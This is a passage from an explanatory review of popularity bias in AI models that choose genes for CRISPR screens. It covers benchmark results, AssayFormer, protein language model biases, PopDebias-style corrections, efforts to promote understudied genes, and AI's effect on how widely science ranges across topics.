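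Within a single screen, Gemini 3.1 Pro's picks covered 34.6 effective groups and GPT-5.6 Sol's covered 29.5, compared with 56.9 for random picks. A narrow search isn't necessarily a fault, because true hits also cluster in pathways, and GPT-5.6 Sol found slightly more hits than Gemini. To tell whether a model's search is too narrow, we would need to compare its spread with that of the true hits, but the team doesn't report how widely the true hits are spread.

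The breadth figures do provide some evidence about popularity. A model that simply named famous genes would give much the same list for every screen. The list of the most frequent past hits, which hardly changes between screens, covers 38.4 groups within a screen and 48.4 across all 20. Gemini's picks cover fewer groups within a screen but 66.2 across all 20, so Gemini must be changing its picks to suit the experiment. (The team used larger samples of genes for the wider comparison, so the two kinds of figure are comparable only between methods.)

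However, pathway breadth does not measure how well known the chosen genes are. A model could cover 50 pathways by naming the most famous gene in each, or name only obscure genes that all belong to one pathway. The measure also leaves out genes that have no recorded pathway, many of which are probably among the least studied. Gemini could therefore choose different genes for every screen and still choose the best-known candidates each time.

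### Handing over to a model trained on past screens

The same team found that a language model works better if it makes only the early picks. They trained a second, much smaller model, AssayFormer, on 1,349 screens published before 2021. It takes a screen's description and the genes tested so far, each marked as a hit or not, and scores all the remaining genes.

The team first trained AssayFormer by giving it the outcomes for a random selection of a screen's genes and having it predict the others. They then had it run complete ten-round searches and rewarded it only for hits beyond those found by a version that wasn't given the results. This second stage taught it to use results rather than rely on genes that are often hits.

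In the combined system, AssayLoop, the language model picks the genes for the first three rounds and AssayFormer picks them for the remaining seven. The team chose when to switch using a separate set of 20 screens.

| Who picks the genes | Enrichment | Share of all hits found | Essential genes among hits found | Effective pathway groups within a screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.04 | 5% | 19% | 56.9 |
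| Past hit frequency | 2.87 | 15% | 99% | 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 25% | 31% | 34.6 |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 | 23% | 41% | 46.7 |
| Gemini, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | 28% | 30% | 46.6 |

Gemini and AssayFormer did about equally well alone, but they did best at different stages. Gemini found many hits in the first rounds and then slowed down, as we might expect once it had named the genes it associated with the topic. AssayFormer started slowly, because it could learn little from the written description, and improved as results came in. In a screen for genes that regulate NF-κB, for example, it had the outcomes of 300 genes by the fourth round, and seeing them raised the number of hits in its next 100 picks from seven to 11.

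The combined system searched more broadly than Gemini and found more hits, which suggests that Gemini missed some because its search was narrow. Replacing Gemini with GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same enrichment of 5.67, so the benefit doesn't depend on one language model. But the test covered only 20 screens, all of them old ones with known answers. Nobody has yet used the system to choose genes in a live experiment.

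AssayFormer's data on genes comes from experiments, so the number of papers on a gene can't directly affect that gene's score, but the model has other biases. About 70% of its training screens measured cell growth or survival, and 41% of the hits it found were essential genes, a higher share than for Gemini. It also has little data on genes that past screens rarely included. When the team removed every training screen of the same broad kind as the test screen, enrichment fell only from 4.83 to 4.59, so the model isn't just repeating the results of similar experiments.

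### Gene descriptions from text and from experiments

AssayFormer represents each gene as a short list of numbers, and the team tested several ways to set the starting values. Their preferred method uses only the table of which genes were hits in which training screens, and gives similar numbers to genes that tend to be hits in the same screens. They compared it with GenePT, which turns written gene summaries into numbers, and with measurements of how switching off genes changes gene activity in K562 leukaemia cells.

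| Source of the starting numbers | Enrichment after first training stage | Enrichment after second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 2.47 | 2.71 |
| GenePT (text) | 1.06 | 2.60 |
| Gene activity in K562 cells | 2.95 | 3.15 |
| Hits in past screens | 3.83 | 4.83 |

With GenePT's numbers, AssayFormer did no better than chance after the first stage and slightly worse than with random numbers after the second. The team also checked how well each set of numbers matched the relationships between genes recorded in four standard databases. GenePT and the K562 data matched them best, yet both were much less useful than past hits. The recorded relationships between genes may therefore be a poor guide to which genes will be hits together.

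This comparison can't show whether text or experimental data is better in general. Past hits have an advantage because they are the same kind of data as the test, and the K562 numbers, which also come from experiments, helped only a little. The team also compressed GenePT's much longer lists of numbers, which may have discarded useful information. Text-derived numbers can evidently help in some designs. In *Virtual CRISPR*, Song, Abdrabou and colleagues (2025) predicted screen results better by using numbers that a language model had produced than by asking a language model directly.

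Text can make genes look similar because their names are alike or because papers mention them together. *MechPert* (Boubnovski Martell, Stoisser et al., 2026) describes a system that predicted how a liver cancer cell would respond to losing the gene NVL. The system confused NVL with its relative VCP, which does a different job in another part of the cell, and predicted largely the opposite of the real response (the correlation between predicted and actual changes was −0.67).

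They also tested whether a language model could choose 50 genes whose results would best predict the effects of altering all the others. Obvious candidates may be less useful for this than for finding hits. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual effects in four human cell lines.

| Cell line | Random genes | Most connected proteins | Genes chosen with a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
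| K562 | 0.404 | 0.230 | 0.536 |
| RPE1 | 0.580 | 0.592 | 0.614 |
| Jurkat | 0.367 | 0.315 | 0.260 |
| HepG2 | 0.261 | 0.247 | 0.181 |

Boubnovski Martell and colleagues conclude that the language model helps in well-characterised cells (K562 and RPE1). But their paper gives the model's K562 result as both 0.536 and 0.336, and only 0.336 fits their headline claim of a 46% improvement over the most connected proteins. If 0.336 is right, random genes did better than the model in three of the four cell lines.

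Choosing the most connected proteins was worse than choosing at random in three of the four cell lines, even though the test used a protein network to make its predictions. Highly connected proteins tend to be well studied, so this is a small piece of evidence that well-studied genes can be a poor choice when the aim is to learn about the rest of the genome.

### The missing test by paper count

No published study seems to have tested whether models favour genes with many papers when picking targets for CRISPR screens. *SciHorizon-GENE* compares genes by research attention, but it tests models on facts about genes rather than having them choose which to test. The CRISPR screen benchmarks compare models' picks with real outcomes, but they sort genes by disease links, pathways or essentiality rather than by research attention.

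Researchers could test a model for this bias directly, because the *AssayBench* data are public and anyone can count a gene's papers. They could group each screen's true hits by paper count and measure what share of each group the model finds. This would show whether the model misses little-studied hits, but not why. To test whether it overrates well-studied genes, they could then compare the hit rates of its lowest-ranked picks among well-studied genes and among little-studied ones.

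## Ways to reduce the bias

Developers can reduce a model's bias towards well-studied genes by changing its training data or adjusting its scores afterwards. Scientists and funders can also change which genes get studied, but this helps a model only once new results are available for training. The clearest controlled test of changing the data comes from chemistry, where researchers could repeat the experiments without the usual human preferences.

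### Training on experiments chosen at random

*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019) examined how chemists make crystals from metal oxides and amines, a large family of nitrogen-containing molecules. Chemists favour certain amines much as biologists favour certain genes. Of the 415 amines in published structures, 70 appeared in 79% of the structures. The Gini coefficient was 0.65, the same as Struck and colleagues found for papers on human genes before 2005.

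To find out whether the popular amines work better, the team ran 548 reactions with 55 amines, choosing the acidity and the amount of amine at random. At least one reaction produced a good crystal for 17 of the 27 popular amines (63%) and for 21 of the 28 others (75%). The difference could easily be chance, but the results give no sign that the popular amines work better. Well-studied genes, by contrast, do seem to be somewhat more important on average.

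The team then trained one set of models on 467 reactions that people had chosen and another on 370 of the random reactions. Both sets of reactions used the same 37 amines, so only the reaction conditions differed. People had run nearly all of their reactions at the same acidity, following a published recipe. The team tested how well the models predicted the outcomes of 110 new reactions, which used 11 amines that were in neither training set. The table compares the best model from each set.

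| | Trained on human-chosen reactions | Trained on random reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 69% | 79% |
| Share of successful reactions it identified | 46% | 85% |
| Chance of ranking a success above a failure | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Only 41 of the 110 reactions succeeded, so a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The model trained on human choices was only slightly more accurate than that. Its main error was predicting failure too often. The two models' predictions differed on 23 reactions, all of which the human-data model predicted would fail and the random-data model predicted would succeed. The random-data model was right about 16 of them.

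The test conditions were also random, which gave an advantage to the model trained on random conditions. A fairer follow-up experiment tested reactions that one model predicted would work and the other predicted would fail. Both models proposed such reactions for two amines, and there the human-data model did slightly better, with 16 successes out of 20 compared with 12 out of 20. Only the random-data model proposed them for six other amines, and at least one reaction worked for each. The model trained on human choices had learned enough about familiar conditions, but little about which other conditions might work.

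Jia and colleagues used prior knowledge to design the random experiments, excluding conditions that were impossible or impractical and making values near the published recipe more likely than distant ones. They also varied the conditions rather than the amines, so the result is only indirect evidence about what would happen if biologists chose genes at random.

Two of the team, Joshua Schrier and Alex Norquist, write in *Rolling the dice again* that they then began new projects by finding the limits within which each variable works, and used robots to run many more reactions. The drawback is that these early experiments aren't designed to produce large crystals, so the chemists have to improve promising reactions later. Schrier and Norquist also caution that random choice is better than relying on people but isn't necessarily the best way to collect training data.

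Genome-wide screens already give biologists data similar to Jia and colleagues' random data. AssayLoop, which starts with a language model and then switches to a model trained on past screens, shows that such data can improve the choice of genes. It doesn't show whether reduced study bias caused the improvement, because the two models differ in many other ways.

### Models trained on sequences and cells

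The number of papers on a gene can't directly affect what a model learns if it is trained only on protein sequences, because genome sequencing has recorded obscure human genes as thoroughly as well-studied ones like TP53. But sequence databases are also biased, covering some species and protein families much better than others.

A protein language model learns to predict missing amino acids, which lets it calculate how likely a whole sequence is. Researchers often treat a high likelihood as a sign that a protein works well. In *Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (2024), Ding and Steinhardt found that the models give higher likelihoods to proteins from certain species, regardless of the type of protein. The main reason is that protein databases contain more sequences from those species. In a post of the same title, Valence Labs reports that species accounted for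 between 26% and 69% of the variation in likelihood, depending on the model, after controlling for the type of protein.

This can mislead people who design proteins. For instance, Ding and Steinhardt found that it can make it harder to design proteins that are more resistant to heat. It should matter much less for ranking human genes, because all the sequences come from the same species.

Differences between protein families are more relevant to human genes. In *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that proteins with more relatives in the training data tend to get higher likelihoods. To predict whether a mutation is harmful, a model compares the likelihood of the mutated sequence with that of the normal one. Nearly every mutation looks harmful if the model is almost certain of every amino acid in the normal sequence, and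 harmless if it is very unsure. The researchers compared models' predictions with 154 experiments that measured how mutations affect proteins, and the predictions were therefore best when the normal sequence had a moderate likelihood.

Using a bigger model does not reliably reduce the bias. The tumour suppressor PTEN is one of the most thoroughly studied human proteins, but predictions from the largest version of the model ESM2, with 15 billion parameters, had a correlation below 0.3 with the measured effects of PTEN mutations on growth. The correlation was also below 0.3 for the smallest version, but 0.55 for a medium-sized version with 150 million parameters. The number of related proteins does not fully explain the likelihoods a model assigns either, since some proteins had high likelihoods without having many relatives.

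The bias also depends on how finely researchers divide the proteins. *CoPeP* (2026) found that its models predicted bacterial proteins much better than those of more complex organisms, but when the proteins were divided into narrower groups, the more common groups had no clear advantage. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models narrowed the gap between viral proteins, which are scarce in the training data, and cellular proteins, but did so unevenly across virus families.

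*The Role of AI-Driven De Novo Protein Design* says developers often correct sequence models by adding sequences from metagenomics, which reads the DNA of whole communities of microbes, or by changing how much weight each training sequence gets. They can also fine-tune a model on the family of proteins they want to design. *Toward the Explainability of Protein Language Models* (2025) describes advice to fine-tune only where a model gives low likelihoods, because doing so elsewhere can make its predictions worse. According to *Evaluating Pretrained Protein Language Model Embeddings as Proxies for Functional Similarity*, accounting for evolutionary relationships between proteins generally improves predictions about mutations.

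Study bias can return when a sequence model describes a protein in words, because its training examples come from curated annotations. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) trained a language model to write such descriptions. Its errors were biased towards the organisms with the most training examples, especially humans. The most common error was a plausible, confident description of the wrong protein family, which only an expert or an independent method could detect.

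Models trained on gene activity in single cells also don't depend directly on how many papers cover each gene, since the measurements cover most genes at once. Their best-documented bias is in whose cells were sampled. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (Rosen-Zvi, Kan-Tor and colleagues, 2026) reports that CellxGene, the largest known source of human single-cell data, consists mostly of samples from adults whose ethnicity is European or unknown. Other datasets may be hard to check for this bias, because only 2.7% of 4,514 abstracts on large-scale molecular studies mentioned ancestry or ethnicity.

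Cell models may still learn more about well-studied genes. Eswaran and colleagues found that the most-studied genes tend to be more active, and a gene that is barely active in the sampled cells gives a model little to learn from. To separate the effect of gene activity from that of research attention, researchers could compare a model's accuracy on well-studied and little-studied genes that are equally active.

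### Scaling down popular answers

Most scientists can't retrain the models they use, but they can change their prompts or how they process the answers. They can split a long candidate list into small groups, though this probably doesn't reduce a model's preference for famous genes. Asking a model to ignore popularity is even simpler, but it doesn't seem to help much. Abdallah and colleagues warned models in multiple-choice tests that popular answers might be wrong. When every wrong answer was more popular than the right one, the warning raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 45.5% to 48.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 42.0% to 37.8%.

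They also developed PopDebias, which corrects a model's probabilities after it has answered. Each possible answer gets a popularity score between 0 and 1, based on Wikipedia page views. The software then estimates b, the strength of the bias on that question. To build the estimator, the researchers take a small set of questions with known answers, by default 10% of the total. They fit a formula that uses the popularity of the options and the model's confidence to predict how much more popular the model's choice is than the right answer. They then use the formula to estimate b for questions whose answers are unknown.

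PopDebias multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight

w = 1 − b × (popularity of this answer / popularity of the most popular answer)

and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the paper's worked example, b is 0.732 and the right answer is C.

| Answer | Popularity | Model's probability | Weight | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 40% | 0.27 | 22% |
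| B | 0.60 | 25% | 0.52 | 27% |
| C | 0.35 | 20% | 0.72 | 30% |
| D | 0.40 | 15% | 0.68 | 21% |

The correction changes the model's choice from A to C. A final step moves all four probabilities closer to 25%, which makes the model less confident but doesn't change the ranking of the answers. If A had been the right answer, the calculation would have been the same, and PopDebias would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

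The next table shows the average accuracy of 22 models on four sets of general-knowledge questions.

| Wrong answers | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| All more popular than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| Chosen at random | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All less popular than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |

The gain of 32 points in the first row is a poor guide to ordinary use, because the right answer was always the least popular of the four. A program could have scored 100% just by always choosing the least popular answer. The gain of 7 points with random wrong answers is more realistic, but it may also be too high, because many of the right answers were obscure.

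The last row is a better check for over-correction because the right answer there is always the most popular one, so a penalty for popularity should lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall, presumably because the estimated b was small. But that estimate depends on the questions used to fit the formula. If the right answers to those questions are much less popular than the right answers to later questions, the correction will be too strong.

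PopDebias doesn't remove the preference entirely. With random wrong answers, the rank correlation between choosing a popular answer and being right was −0.29 before the correction and −0.11 after it.

A version of the method for genes could use paper counts in place of page views, but most commercial models don't provide the probabilities it needs. The method also needs known answers. Answers taken from solved patient cases would mostly be genes that doctors already recognise, so the formula would underestimate the bias. Hits from genome-wide screens would be a better choice.

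### When a correction goes too far

The right strength for a correction depends on how often well-studied genes are the correct answer. Suppose a model chooses between two genes in each of 100 cases. The well-studied gene has a popularity of 1 and the other 0.1, and the model always gives the well-studied gene a probability of 70%. The table shows the effect of the PopDebias weights at three strengths.

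| Strength of correction (b) | Corrected probability of the well-studied gene | Right choices if it is the answer in 70 cases | Right choices if it is the answer in 40 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 70 | 40 |
| 0.7 | 43% | 30 | 60 |

If the well-studied gene is the answer in 70 of the 100 cases, the model's original probability was correct, and the strongest correction lowers its accuracy from 70% to 30%. If the well-studied gene is the answer in only 40 cases, the model was biased, and the same correction raises its accuracy from 40% to 60%. The milder correction changes the probabilities but none of the choices. A team that looked only at the model's output couldn't tell whether the model was biased.

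Even in the first situation, a laboratory looking for new biology might accept the lower accuracy, because the 30 correct choices after the correction are all little-studied genes that the original model would have missed.

### Discounting hubs in a knowledge graph

Developers of graph models can discount hubs, the nodes with links to many others, during training. *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs* (Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita, 2025) describes REx, a program trained to explain why an existing drug might treat another disease. REx starts at the drug and moves from node to node to find a path to the disease. One path might link sunitinib to renal cancer because sunitinib is a cancer drug, cancer drugs treat cancer, and renal cancer is a cancer. This path is accurate, but it passes through hubs and doesn't explain how the drug works.

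REx earns a reward only if it reaches the right disease, and the reward is larger if the route passes through nodes with few links. The basic measure of a node's information content is

IC = −log(d / m)

where d is the number of links the node has and m is the number of links in the graph. In a graph with 2.2 million links, a node with 10,000 links has an information content of 7.8 if the logarithm is to base 2, and a node with ten links has 17.7. The size of the reward depends on the average over the whole route.

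The version of this measure that worked best first groups nodes with similar meanings, because a heavily studied subject may have several nodes for nearly the same thing. It then counts each type of link separately. The table shows how well REx ranked the right diseases in three graphs, using mean reciprocal rank, where 1 is a perfect score.

| | Hetionet | OREGANO | PrimeKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reward for less-connected nodes | 0.392 | 0.244 | 0.376 |
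| With the reward | 0.427 | 0.278 | 0.376 |

The reward helped in two graphs and did no harm in the third. But the basic formula, which discounts nodes by their total number of links, scored 0.391 on Hetionet, no better than without the reward. Grouping similar nodes without separating the types of link lowered the score to 0.370. The gain therefore depended on counting each type of link separately.

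Separate counts could also miss some problematic hubs. UBC, for example, has only one link to a disease in Hetionet, so counting only disease links could make it look like a rare and informative node. Rewarding rare nodes could also favor nodes that have few links only because the evidence for them is thin or wrong.

Nunes and colleagues asked two life-science graduates to rate ten of REx's explanations against those of an earlier program, and both generally preferred REx's. That is encouraging for scientists who want to understand a suggestion. But the ranking test used known treatments, so it doesn't show whether REx would find more little-studied genes, and many of REx's paths through Hetionet relied on shared side effects rather than genes.

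### Changing which genes people study

No correction to a model's scores can supply knowledge that nobody has. If a model has no information about a gene, raising the gene's score only adds a random candidate to the list. Only new experiments can provide that information, so some researchers have tried to change how scientists choose which genes to study.

Richardson and colleagues built a free program called *Find My Understudied Genes* for scientists who have just finished a genome-wide experiment. Users load a list of hits and filter it by features that affect whether a gene is practical to study, such as whether it has a counterpart in a laboratory animal. One filter finds genes that researchers have studied in general but not in the user's disease. The program shows the number of papers on the genes in the original list and on those that remain after filtering, so users can see whether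 their filters favour well-studied genes. Users choose which genes to pursue, because laboratories can do different experiments.

The team used an early version to look for neglected genes in ageing. One candidate was *Sfpq*, which becomes less active as mice age. Other researchers had shown that cells need *Sfpq* to copy long genes into RNA, so the team suspected that long genes become less active with age. They confirmed this in several species and published the result in December 2022. Two other groups published similar findings within about three months.

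The program therefore helped its developers make a real discovery, but that discovery was more about gene length than about *Sfpq*, and the other two groups reached it in different ways. Richardson and colleagues don't report how many other scientists use the program or whether it changes which genes they choose.

Funders can also direct money at neglected genes. The Illuminating the Druggable Genome programme of the US National Institutes of Health concentrated on little-studied members of three families of proteins that drugs often act on. It published lists of these proteins, built a public database and paid for research tools. Such tools could matter a good deal, since authors tend to name hits for which tools already exist. The Understudied Proteins Initiative, which a group of scientists proposed in 2022, aims to use large-scale experiments to link each uncharacterised protein to better-known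 ones, so that other laboratories have a reason to study it and an idea of where to begin.

In the Unknome project, Rocha and colleagues tested 260 neglected genes in fruit flies. They found that 62 were essential, then tested the rest for other effects. Some affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress, and follow-up experiments confirmed that two contribute to male fertility. This is strong evidence that studying obscure genes can lead to discoveries, but it does not show whether other biologists then go on to study those genes.

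Researchers' attention across the whole genome barely shifted in the decade that Phan and colleagues studied. The programmes may still have worked, because the proteins they targeted are a small part of the genome and papers can take years to appear. A fairer test would compare the number of new papers on the targeted proteins with the number on similar proteins that no programme had chosen. The rapid growth in the record for the Parkinson's gene PARK7 suggests that focused effort can work quickly.

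Changing what authors write might be cheaper than funding new experiments. Richardson and colleagues suggest a controlled trial in which papers on genome-wide experiments would name randomly chosen hits in their abstracts, even if the authors hadn't studied those genes further. Later papers would show whether a mention is enough to get other researchers to study a gene. The change would also add little-studied genes to the abstracts that language models learn from, each with an experimental result. The main drawback is that an abstract has room for only a few names.

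## What the bias means for trusting AI-directed research

When a model that mostly names famous genes suggests an obscure one, the suggestion may deserve extra attention, because the evidence may have been strong enough to overcome the model's bias. But the model may also have learned so little about obscure genes that it names them almost at random, and a scientist who knows only that the model is biased can't tell which is true.

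### Trusting a single recommendation

Suppose a laboratory could test 4,000 genes, half of them popular and half obscure, and that 5% of each half are true hits. A model lists 60% of the hits and 20% of the non-hits among the popular genes, but only 15% of the hits and 1% of the non-hits among the obscure ones.

| | Popular genes | Obscure genes |
|---|---|---|
| Hits on the list | 60 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
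| Non-hits on the list | 380 of 1,900 | 19 of 1,900 |
| Chance that a listed gene is a hit | 60 in 440 (14%) | 15 in 34 (44%) |
| Chance that an unlisted gene is a hit | 40 in 1,560 (2.6%) | 85 in 1,966 (4.3%) |

Popular genes make up 93% of the model's list but only half of the true hits, so the model is strongly biased toward them. Yet among the listed genes, an obscure one is about three times as likely to be a hit as a popular one.

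This happens because how strongly a listing suggests a hit depends on how much more often the model lists hits than non-hits. Among popular genes, a hit is three times as likely as a non-hit to make the list (60% compared with 20%). Among obscure genes, it is 15 times as likely (15% compared with 1%). Before anyone consults the model, the odds that a gene is a hit are 1 to 19. A listing raises those odds to 3 to 19 for a popular gene, a probability of 14%, and to 15 to 19 for an obscure gene, or 44%.

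A gene's absence from the list is much weaker evidence than its presence. The model leaves out nearly all obscure genes, so an unlisted one still has a 4.3% chance of being a hit, compared with 5% before the list was made. A scientist who already has a reason to suspect an obscure gene therefore shouldn't drop it because a model didn't list it. But absence isn't a reason to test a gene either. The unlisted obscure genes include 85 hits, more than the 75 on the whole list, but finding them would take 1,966 tests, or about 23 per hit.

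Now suppose the model has learned nothing about obscure genes and lists 1% of them at random. It would list one of the 100 hits and 19 of the 1,900 others, so 5% of the listed obscure genes would be hits, the same rate as picking obscure genes at random without the model. The list would look much the same as before, but the scientist would now do better to test the popular genes on it.

Even when the model has learned something, its obscure picks can easily lose their advantage. If it listed 5% of the obscure non-hits instead of 1%, a listed obscure gene would be a hit only 14% of the time, no better than a popular one. The example also assumes that obscure genes are hits as often as popular ones. Suppose instead that 2% of obscure genes and 8% of popular genes were hits, a fourfold gap like the one Stoeger's team found in 2018 for its measures of importance. With the model still listing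 1% of the obscure non-hits, a listed obscure gene would be a hit 23% of the time and a listed popular gene 21%.

Published tests don't show how closely real models resemble either version. Shringarpure and colleagues found that language models identified causal genes less often when the genes had fewer papers, which fits the difference between 60% and 15%. They didn't report how often a model was right when it chose a little-studied gene, which is the number a scientist needs here. GPT-4 invented a "TOR3A syndrome," which suggests that some obscure picks are confusions with better-known related genes.

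A laboratory could tell fairly cheaply whether a model's obscure picks are informed or guesses by testing 34 of them. It would expect 15 hits from the informed model and fewer than two from the one whose picks are guesses. The result might differ between topics, so a good record in cancer screens wouldn't justify trusting the same model's obscure picks for a skin disease.

### Whether a field becomes more or less concentrated

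A laboratory's choices also affect what other scientists and later models learn. To see how a skew can grow, suppose each gene receives new papers in proportion to its past papers raised to some power a:

share of new papers = nᵢ^a / Σⱼ nⱼ^a

where nᵢ is the number of past papers on gene i. Take two genes with 90 and 10 papers, and let scientists publish 100 new papers, then another 100 after recalculating the shares.

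| Power | Leader's share of the first 100 new papers | Leader's share of all papers after 100 | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 82.5% | 78% |
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 93% | 95% |

With a power of 1, the leader keeps getting more papers than its rival, but its share doesn't change. A higher power eventually gives the leader nearly all the papers, while a lower one brings the two genes towards equality. Haynes and colleagues used rules of this kind to simulate the growth of the Gene Ontology. We would expect a power slightly below 1 to produce the small fall in inequality that Phan and colleagues measured for papers.

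Suppose scientists published on whatever genes a model picked. A model that reproduced the literature's skew in full would act like a power of 1 and keep the field as lopsided as before. A model that amplified the skew would act like a power above 1. A model that inherited only part of the skew would make the field more even, although it would still favour famous genes more than the true answers justify. A biased model can therefore improve on the choices scientists already make.

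The outcome also depends on which results scientists publish. Suppose the popular genes in the earlier example have 90% of past papers. If every gene on the model's list gets one new paper, 93% of the new papers go to popular genes and the field becomes more concentrated, as it would with a power of about 1.2. If only the hits confirmed by experiment get a paper, the popular share of new papers falls to 80% and the field becomes less concentrated, as it would with a power of about 0.6. Agents that learn from the results of each round could move further from the famous genes, though most still rely heavily on their priors.

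AI would have a smaller effect if it directed only part of the research. If scientists chose half of the new papers with a power of 1 and AI chose the other half with a power of 1.5, the leader's share after 100 new papers would be 91.6%, compared with 93% if AI chose them all. But the new papers would also become training text, so the next model would learn from a slightly more uneven literature.

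Nobody seems to have estimated this power separately for gene papers that used AI and those that didn't. Researchers could do so by checking, in each group of recent papers, how steeply the chance of studying a gene rises with its past paper count. They would have to compare laboratories with similar interests, because a cancer laboratory will write about TP53 with or without AI.

### AI use and the range of research topics

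The closest evidence concerns research topics across the natural sciences. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI, based on titles and abstracts, and checked its decisions against experts' labels. It identified 310,957, or 0.75% of the total.

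To measure how wide a range of topics a set of papers covers, the researchers turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding of 768 numbers, much as GenePT does with gene summaries. They treated each embedding as a point in space and measured the distance from the centre of a sample of papers to the farthest paper. The median distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers than for other papers. AI papers covered a narrower range of topics in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

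The comparison shows that AI papers are closer together in topic than other papers. The paper's abstract goes beyond this evidence when it says that AI shrinks the range of topics scientists study by 4.63%. AI papers were less than 1% of the total, and if scientists wrote them in addition to their other work, the range of science as a whole may not have shrunk at all.

Some of the difference may also come from shared vocabulary. Two papers on unrelated diseases would probably be closer together if both abstracts described training a neural network. One unusual paper can also determine the distance for a whole sample, though the researchers took 1,000 samples in each field. AI papers were also more concentrated on a second measure, which shows how evenly papers are spread across topics, so the result doesn't depend only on outliers.

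Hao and colleagues examined why scientists used AI on some topics more than others. AI use was related to the amount of available data, but had almost no relationship with a topic's popularity, earlier impact or funding priority. For genes, this could strengthen or weaken the bias toward well-studied ones. Famous genes have the most annotations, protein structures and patient studies. But genome-wide screens provide data on thousands of obscure genes at once, and a laboratory that used AI to analyse that data could have a wider choice of genes than before.

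The bias that language models learn from text can't explain most of this narrowing. The most common methods in the study were older ones, such as support vector machines and principal component analysis, which find patterns in whatever data a scientist supplies and aren't pretrained on the literature. Results for the period since large language models became widely available were consistent with earlier ones, but Hao and colleagues call that part of the analysis preliminary.

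They also found that papers citing the same AI paper cited each other 22% less than papers citing the same non-AI paper did. Citations were more concentrated too, with a Gini coefficient of 0.754 for AI papers and 0.690 for others. The researchers call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work near the same popular result without building on each other's work. However, an AI paper and the papers that cited it covered a 3.46% wider range of topics on average.

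Individual scientists have good reasons to use AI anyway. Those who did published about three times as many papers per year and received nearly five times as many citations as those who didn't. Junior scientists who used AI were also expected to lead their own projects 1.37 years sooner. These differences may arise because more ambitious or better-funded scientists adopted AI first. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage, but acknowledge that they can't fully establish its cause.

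*Does artificial intelligence advance science?* (2026) is more favourable, finding that research using AI scored higher on two measures of novelty and two of citation impact. The effect depended on how scientists used AI, and papers that adapted it to a field's own problems did especially well on one of the novelty measures and on citations. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' findings, because ten papers about the same well-known gene could each count as novel by connecting it to something new.

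Other responses focus on what drives scientists' choices. The University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, a page about the project by Hao and colleagues, argues that local incentives push scientists to optimise what they already know. It calls for AI systems "tuned to surprise". The psoriasis team did something similar by prioritising hits that the literature wouldn't have predicted.

In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth objects to treating AI as a way to speed up science without asking what is slowing it down. He quotes a comparison with widening a road when the obstacle is a tollbooth. In gene research, the obstacle may come after the experiment. Richardson and colleagues found that screens already identify thousands of genes, but authors name only a few in their abstracts. A model that finds more hits wouldn't change that unless it also influenced which ones researchers pursued.

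Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, treat human judgement as indispensable, particularly where data are sparse, as they are for obscure genes. But human judgement also produced the uneven literature, so an expert reviewing a model's list could remove genes that the model was right to include. It might be safer to ask experts whether an experiment on a gene is feasible, and give less weight to whether the gene sounds plausible to them.

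### How language models score research

Language models could also affect what scientists study if universities or funders used them to judge research. In *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, score 73,489 articles from 15 health and life sciences journals. They rated each article's overall quality from one to four stars, using the rigour, originality and significance criteria of Britain's national research assessment. Thelwall averaged five scores for each article, split the articles at the median score, and looked for words more common in one half than in the other.

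The table shows some of the results for GPT-OSS-120B when it read only titles and abstracts.

| Word | Share of higher-scoring articles that used it | Share of lower-scoring articles that used it |
|---|---|---|
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

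The model gave higher scores to research on genes, cells and viruses than to research on patients and students. Differences between journals don't fully explain this, because "gene" was also linked to higher scores within four of the 15 journals, and "patients" to lower scores within six. But Thelwall couldn't tell whether the model was biased or the research on genes was better. The strongest pattern involved style, with the word "we" appearing in 55.5% of the higher-scoring articles and 39.1% of the others.

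Comparing the models gives clearer evidence of bias. GPT-OSS-120B gave relatively higher scores to research on viruses and genomes, while Gemma 3 27B did so for research on machine learning. Both models scored the same articles, so at least one must have scored some topics wrongly, though the comparison doesn't show which model.

These results don't show that either model scores papers on famous genes higher. A model could rate all genetics papers above all questionnaire studies and still give papers on TP53 and C1orf106 similar scores. The higher scores for articles that used the word "novel" might even help papers on neglected genes. Thelwall also mentions earlier work in which language models gave higher scores to more cited articles. That pattern wouldn't necessarily favour famous genes, though, because Richardson and colleagues found that papers on a single less-studied gene had a citation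 advantage.

A more direct test would be to give a model the same abstract several times, changing only the gene's name. If an invented result about TP53 consistently scored higher than the same result about C1orf106, the name must have caused the difference. The result would need to be equally believable for both genes, because a model should give a low score to a claim that contradicts what people know about TP53.

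### How obscure are the discoveries credited to AI?

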